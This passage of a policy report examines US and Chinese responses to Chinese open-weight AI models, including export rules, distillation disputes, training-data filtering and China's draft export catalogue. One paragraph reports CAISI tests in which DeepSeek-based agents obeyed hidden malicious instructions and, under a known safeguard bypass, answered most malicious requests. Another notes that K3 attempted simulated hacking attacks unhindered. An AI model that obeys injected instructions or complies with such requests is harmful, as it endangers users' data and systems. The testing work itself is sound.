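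The study has weaknesses as a basis for a permanent decision. OpenAI was testing its own model, which it wanted to release. OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use and train models. If it later finds that gpt-oss is more dangerous than it thought, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The second question also covered only biology, and because it found a possible slight increase, the problem in the numerical example could still arise. OpenAI could reasonably accept one small increase, but the next developer can then count gpt-oss among the models already available and add another. A regulator could limit this by comparing each new model with the open models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

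### An export rule with a moving threshold

The US government briefly adopted a similar idea as a regulation. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Besides controlling exports of AI chips, it required a licence to send a closed model's weights to much of the world if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model.

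The reasoning was that guarding a closed model's weights achieves little if a foreign government can download a better model. But the rule also meant that any open-weight developer, including a Chinese one, could end the controls on American models by publishing a stronger one. Under a rule like this, K3's release could have removed the licence requirement from every closed model it surpassed. American companies could still have kept those weights secret, and most would have had good commercial reasons to.

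Such a rule also needs a way to decide which of two models is more powerful. R1 appeared a week after the rule and rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests, but DeepSeek had trained it with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. R1 might have raised a threshold based on test scores, but it would not have raised one based on training computation.

Companies never had to work under these controls. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule placed in a second tier, but did not cite the treatment of open-weight models as a reason. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a moving threshold works.

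### Filtering the training data

Developers can still choose to withhold capabilities as the baseline rises. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). TNW reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

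By this account, Moonshot released a less capable model than it could have, so competition does not always lower safety standards. But the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

Filtering may not be able to remove much more than that, because hacking also depends on general skills in programming and carrying out long tasks, which developers want to improve for ordinary work.

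Filtering training data can keep some protection in place after a release, whereas refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in the weights. Someone who wants knowledge that the model never learned has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more effort and skill than undoing refusal training.

A developer that wants to show that its new open model adds little to existing hacking ability now has to compare it with a model that scores 81% on this test. Without the filtering, that model would have scored 90.5%.

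## How the United States and its AI companies responded

US officials have often threatened to restrict Chinese open-weight models, but most of their measures have targeted particular companies or the chips those companies use. After R1, states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek from official devices, while the Trump administration considered wider restrictions but dropped them. After K3, senior officials again discussed a ban but did not impose one. In early December 2026, American companies could still download Chinese weights and build products on them.

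### Device bans and dropped plans

Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The US Navy and NASA also told staff not to use it. These bans mainly addressed DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to servers in China, and had less effect on the use of R1's weights.

In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a similar ban for federal devices. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. Critics feared it would make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime, but it did not pass. Congress adopted a narrower rule in the defence act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

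Officials also discussed broader measures in private. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, they considered four in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cybersecurity office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
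- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Anyone sending certain American goods, software or technology to a foreign organisation on the Entity List needs a licence. Formally, a listing limits what a laboratory can get from the United States, and downloading its published weights doesn't send it anything. A listing could still deter customers and hosts, and one of Axios' sources expected it to cut off American access to the laboratory's models in practice.

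The order on hosting might have had the largest effect, since few users run large models themselves and no host can guarantee the security of a model whose training data it has never seen. A large cloud company might have accepted that risk for a popular model, but small hosts could hardly have done so.

Officials who worried that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four measures. The White House's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, instead encouraged American developers to publish open models, though it left the decision to each developer. It recommended making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It also directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and official propaganda.

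The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, soon gave officials some evidence of security problems. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that CAISI tested whether hidden malicious instructions could take over AI agents. Agents running the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running American models. In another test, CAISI used a known technique for bypassing safeguards, and the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for an American model.

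### The dispute before K3

In April, three months before Moonshot announced K3, the White House accused Chinese laboratories of large-scale copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department also sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments. TechRadar reported that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

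By June, a committee from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The list had gone without additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told the Miami Herald that trade policy was overshadowing a national security tool.

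On 15 July, the day before K3's announcement, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) described weeks of talk in Washington about a coming White House move. Officials were already checking Chinese models for censorship and hidden flaws. One option was to label the models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government.

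K3 therefore did not start this debate, but probably made it more urgent, since officials began naming K3 and Moonshot in public statements within a week. According to Axios, the idea of a ban also returned because Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been an important voice in the earlier discussions, had left and officials more concerned with national security had gained influence.

### Legitimate distillation and theft

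On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. According to The Express Tribune (2026), he alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such servers in Thailand, probably for training. The Commerce Department was investigating Chinese firms' use of these chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

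Fable 5 was still one of Anthropic's newest models in mid-June, a month before K3's announcement, so its outputs could probably only have been used in the last stages of K3's training. China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

In posts quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios also wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that covert, large-scale distillation to steal American technology was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such theft.

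This distinction depends on how a developer obtained its training data. It would let the government punish Moonshot for using fraudulent accounts without treating the publication of weights as an offence. But it would be hard to apply to users. An American company that downloads K3 cannot tell from the weights whether Moonshot copied anything, so it might avoid the model to be safe. Supporters of open models told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that this caution could spread to models whose developers had copied nothing.

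### The joint test of K3

On 23 July, four days before the planned release of K3's weights, AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to compare earlier models. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

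The results weakened the case for emergency action because K3 was clearly worse at hacking than closed models already on the market. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The real danger may be lower, since the simulated network had no active defenders and K3's overall rating came from the 41 browser tasks alone.

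The comparison also understates K3's usefulness to criminals. The testers switched off the American models' extra safeguards to measure their full ability, but anyone using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards first. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3's weakness was also reassuring only temporarily, because K3.1 Pro later did well in AISI's tests.

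### A ban considered and postponed

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating how far to intervene, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese companies that make open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September.

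Diplomacy may also explain the restraint. The administration held back the DeepSeek listing in June to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, before the technology companies began their July campaign. The campaign may have had more effect on the proposal about cloud companies, which would have directly hurt American businesses.

Meanwhile, the government was finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials can examine a powerful model for national security risks for up to 30 days before its launch (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). On 3 August, the administration said the framework was finished but did not publish it.

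Developers can submit closed models for review under the framework. The framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on developers cooperating before a release. It is unclear whether the White House's September accord on AI covers open weights.

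### The September advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

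Billions of tokens can make a real difference to a model. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples of R1's outputs, or 2.4 billion tokens assuming an average of 3,000 per example. But the agencies went further, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. The number of tokens does not establish that, since developers train large models on trillions of them.

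The advisory warned American developers to protect their models but did not penalise the six companies. In 2025, officials had considered a different advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models.

### What officials did by December

The clearest restriction on a Chinese developer of open models was an order the Department of Homeland Security published on 20 October, which required civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems. The department did not say which security threats had prompted the order, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek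 From Government Use* (2026).

The phrase about other companies' products could cover far more than DeepSeek's own products. The leading American open-weight model of November 2025, for example, was a fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model. A company that sells software to federal agencies may therefore have to find out which models its suppliers used to build their products.

The order is dated 24 July, eight days after K3's announcement, but it was probably not a response to K3. It followed a recommendation from a federal council on supply-chain security, which would have taken time to prepare, and the order named DeepSeek rather than Moonshot. China's Commerce Ministry called the order an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

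The table lists the main US measures against Chinese technology companies between June and November 2026.

| Date | Measure | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Additions to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others | Alleged military links |
| 24 July, published 20 October | Removal from civilian agencies | DeepSeek | Supply-chain security |
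| 8 September | Public advisory | Six AI companies | Distillation |
| 19 October | Sanctions | Five companies linked to a former Google engineer | Theft of trade secrets |
| 16 November | New export rule | Chinese AI companies that use American chips remotely | Access to advanced chips |
| 24 November | Additions to the Entity List | An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed | Suspected diversion of chips to China |

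Some of these measures may still affect open models. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon may not buy goods or services that a company on its list produced or developed (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026). This could become a problem for contractors whose products include Alibaba's Qwen models.

Bessent seems not to have carried out his threat so far. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. The October sanctions concerned a different dispute, in which a jury had convicted the engineer Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex*, 2026). The Entity List additions in November concerned chips (ChinaTechNews,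 *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

The November chip rule has a closer connection to K3. It restricts sales of AI chips to foreign data centres that rent out computing (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand through a similar arrangement. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said China had exploited such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026), so K3 may have strengthened the argument for the rule without being the reason for it.

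### The July letter

On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers more control. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can easily trace or reverse changes to a released model. But they said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They asked the government to fund shared data and tools, improve access to computing and avoid premature restrictions.

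OpenAI and Google joined the letter's original 25 signatories over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon also signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Two days before the letter, 179 start-ups had written to the administration to oppose a ban on foreign models, which they said would "function as a tax on intelligence".

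The July letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it in support of American open models and still want restrictions on Chinese ones. This may be why OpenAI was able to join. A few days earlier, OpenAI had told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly reject a ban (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

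Other OpenAI executives were more critical. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and predicted that the administration would create large regulatory risks around Chinese ones. Another executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

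### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether a model's weights are public matters little to that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army.

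Amodei is also concerned about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may make these more likely. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
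- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them.
- It should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

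Amodei agreed with much of the July letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while organising a defence would take years even if everything went well. His example does not refute the letter's claim about cybersecurity, where Hugging Face staff had just used an open model to investigate a break-in. Defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population, so the best policy may differ between biology and cybersecurity.

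### Security and self-interest

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI from outside, saw the talk of a ban as an attempt to protect Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote in a post on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap open models threatened the prices their revenue depended on. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

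Reports of lobbying lend this some support. The New York Times reported in July that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but The Information separately reported that the two companies shared an agenda in Washington, where they were warning about Chinese open models and wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI too. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months.

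Anthropic's denial is consistent with the first two reports, because a company can lobby for sanctions or stricter tests without asking for a ban. The denial conflicts with the account from Axios' source only if Anthropic was one of the laboratories, and the source did not say whether it was. Amodei had also set out similar concerns in an essay six months earlier, so he did not invent them in response to K3.

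Still, the three measures he supports would help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. A testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic, but it could be harder on developers of open models, because Anthropic could rely on filters and monitoring to pass, while an open model would need to be safe without them. That may be the right standard even if the burden is unequal.

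The companies on the other side also have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Microsoft and Google can charge for hosting open models, and start-ups such as Replit want cheaper models to build on. Sacks's argument about motives therefore applies to many of the letter's signatories too, and it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

CAISI's tests show that some DeepSeek models were easy to hijack, but not that all Chinese models have this weakness or that open weights cause it. The results give companies a good reason to keep such models away from their passwords and private files. A ban on Chinese models would prevent American researchers from examining them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

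OpenAI and Anthropic supported different versions of a Massachusetts AI bill. Anthropic supported one that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the results and penalties for violations. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic's support for the stricter version is some evidence that it did not want safety rules only for its competitors.

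### Stricter treatment for closed models

The strongest government action against a particular model in 2026 targeted an American company. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gioino says the order forced Anthropic to take both models offline worldwide. Both accounts can be true, because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Fable 5 was on sale again by the time K3 appeared in July. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

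Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the same month. A customer who had lost access to Claude could switch to a fairly strong model that no American agency could turn off. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, warned the administration in August that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Saif Khan, an expert on AI policy, had made a similar prediction at a June panel, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

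There is little evidence yet of how many customers switched for this reason. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that lower costs and the ability to fine-tune the models mattered more, although the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse. Ramp's figures for July showed Anthropic still gaining business customers. But Ramp mostly serves American companies, so its data would miss much of any reaction abroad.

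Some difference in treatment was reasonable, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were more capable than GLM-5.2. Anthropic's warnings may also have drawn attention to them. About five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics accused the company of helping to bring the restriction on itself, but the word count does not show that officials acted because Anthropic talked more about risk.

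The review framework is harder to justify on grounds of capability. It asks developers to submit closed models, which they can still correct or withdraw after launch, but not open models that are already released and can no longer be corrected or withdrawn. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. The difference also has a practical reason, since officials can make an agreement with a company that wants their goodwill but have no similar influence over Moonshot, and a review after release would come too late to keep the weights private.

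Mandatory tests before release would reduce this imbalance among American developers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes giving the leading laboratories the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. American businesses would then have more alternatives to Chinese models, but competitors could distill the published models more easily.

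## How China promoted and then began to control open releases

The United States had no direct way to stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights, but China did. For a year and a half after R1, the Chinese government let companies publish their strongest models, and its leader, Xi Jinping, publicly encouraged openness. In October 2026 the government proposed treating new releases of the largest models as technology exports that need an automatic licence. Officials had begun discussing limits before K3 appeared.

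### What China gained

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace Chinese interest in open models to two shocks in late 2022. In October, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and in November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China. Chinese laboratories hurried to build their own models, and open-weight models soon became central to that effort.

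Graham Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that R1 showed China was closer to the frontier than people abroad, and probably many Chinese officials, had assumed. Alibaba's Qwen models later put Chinese technology into everyday use abroad. Webster thinks that people who build on these models may come to see China more favourably and buy more from its cloud companies. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says the models are popular because they perform close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost.

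Open weights also eased a problem that the chip controls had created. A Chinese developer with too few advanced chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving its current customers. Once it publishes the weights, foreign hosts can serve many of those customers on their own chips, including types that Chinese companies cannot legally buy. Other companies could therefore take on the subscribers Moonshot had turned away after announcing K3. A developer may earn little from such customers, but Webster points out that start-ups gain attention, which helps them attract investors and staff.

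Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes how China is using the quality of its models to support its bid to set global rules for AI. WAICO is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Webster adds that cheap, capable open models challenge the high prices of American companies, which may please leaders who resent the chip controls.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish their models, so officials mostly just had to let them. The government's promotion of open releases does not mean that it ordered them.

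### Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said, in Webster's translation, that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

Webster disagrees, because Xi paired openness with control. Xi presented four views on international AI development. In one he called for openness and shared benefits, and in the next for greater awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable. He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has long made this pairing. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on both.

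China's 2017 AI plan already used the words "open source and openness", which now seem to describe large language models, but its drafters could not have had those models in mind. Webster concludes that the government wants both open models and control over them, and had not decided how to balance the two.

Webster then considers what might turn officials against open releases. He finds it unlikely that dissidents could use an open model to get around censorship and organise a revolt, though people often suggest this. A dissident would still have to reach other people through Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor what they write. The models also have some political discipline trained into their weights, and running the best ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

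He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could more plausibly change officials' minds, but that officials had not changed their minds by August, since the government could have prevented the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 and did not. Inaction can also mean that nobody in government examined a model in time. K3 is the most informative of the three because Moonshot announced it 11 days before it planned to publish the weights. Officials knew about the planned release, were already discussing limits on downloads, and still let Moonshot go ahead.

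### The talks in June and July

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the discussions to June. The Ministry of Commerce led them, and they involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not made any decisions or published any rules.

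Reuters reported in July that the talks covered foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* summarises a 21 July Financial Times report that officials had discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights and companies' transfers of important training data abroad. Foreign customers would still be able to use the models as a service.

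Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing was trying to balance competitive models, security risk and controllability. A ban on foreign downloads would have reduced security risk and increased control, but made Chinese models less competitive. The proposal that followed in October was much milder than a ban.

### The October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) invited comments until 15 November.

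The draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. The prohibited technologies include AI-driven tools that generate and vary malicious code. According to Rong Zhihui's *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026), in the magazine South Reviews, they also include the core technology of models trained on "core" national data, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or the most sensitive government functions.

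The restricted list matters more to developers of general-purpose models. By Rong's account, a large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model trained on "important" data, a less sensitive class than core data, is restricted too.

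The size condition catches some models that the computing condition might miss. A common approximation for the operations used in a model's main training stage is

6 × active weights × training tokens.

K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 160 trillion tokens. Its 2.8 trillion total weights exceed the size limit regardless of how long Moonshot trained it. Rong also puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 above 2 trillion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it among the world's top ten.

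That ranking condition depends on other developers' releases, so a Chinese model could leave the restricted group once ten better ones appeared, without becoming any less capable. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also had a limit that moved with other companies' releases.

For agents, the draft restricts planning technology that can divide a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the division and 90% success on the individual steps. It also restricts technology that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, or selects correctly from at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time, if it meets some further tests. The planning limit is lower than it looks, because an agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole chain only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Rong expects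 that agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could fall under these limits.

The draft also restricts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, some chip designs, and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. Companies may still sell finished chips abroad.

### Services, copies and published weights

How a restricted model is treated depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. Foreign customers can use a model through an API while its weights stay in China, but installing it on their machines sends a copy abroad. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported it in Xinhua's *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*.

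| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Has already published the technology | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the technology for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
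| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

K3's weights are outside the controls because they were public before October, but a successor with as many weights would need a licence when Moonshot first published it. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also distinguished between past and future publication, noting that future open releases could get automatic licences. The ministry described the process as export "upon filing" in nearly all cases.

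An automatic licence places little burden on a developer, but it requires the developer to tell the government before a release. It also gives officials a procedure they could later make less automatic. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still letting developers release open models but is making clear that it can stop them.

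The draft leaves developers some reason to keep publishing. To install Ernie 5.0, a closed model, in a foreign bank's data centre, Baidu would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If Baidu published the weights under an automatic licence, the bank could download them and install the model itself. Companies can still sell API access without publishing, so the incentive is strongest for developers whose customers insist on running a model themselves.

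The ban on malicious-code technology could still reach much further than these exemptions suggest. Many general-purpose models can write malicious code, and K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The ban would hardly affect open models if officials applied it only to specialised tools, but they could stop the most capable releases altogether by applying it to any model that can write such code.

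### Registration and the first releases

The licensing rules were only a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect on 16 October and remains in force until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can require registration in other cases. The requirement also covers transfers that were already under way.

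Exporters fill in the recipient, country, intended use and expected price on the form. These details suit a sale to one customer better than a release that anyone can download. But an open licence permits use abroad, so a developer that publishes a listed model seems to need to register. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in Jinrongjie's *Ministry of Commerce Responds on Adding AI to the Export Catalogue* (2026). The ministry said it wanted to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks.

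DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within six days. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, announced on 22 October that both had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account had an interest in calming foreign customers, but the announcement still suggests that officials wanted the system to look quick and easy. Both companies already had customers abroad, so registration did not open a new market to them.

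EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest model, were public. This shows that publication continued after the draft appeared, but it is weaker evidence about the registration system, because Z.ai might have judged that the model was not on the list.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments. On 23 October, a week after the draft came out, the company had said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The draft probably didn't prompt the removal, because developers have to filter data before training on it, and training a large model takes far longer than a week. Moonshot might have been responding to the talks that began in June, to the American and British tests of K3 in July, or to its own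 concerns.

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in mid-November. The draft did not require this, because an open release could have received an automatic licence.

### Why Beijing acted

The ministry said its main reason for controlling AI technology was misuse. It warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use tools that generate malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. The timing fits this explanation, because the export talks began about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation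 strategy*, the researcher Mark Witzke predicted that China might come to see models with such abilities as too dangerous to release, especially openly.

The draft's details only partly fit the explanation that the government mainly fears hackers. The draft bans malicious-code tools and does not cover API access, where a developer can watch for abuse. But it grants an automatic licence for publishing a model openly, while requiring an ordinary licence to install one for a single known customer. A government mainly afraid of hackers would have reason to do the opposite, because hackers can download a published model. The number of weights is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

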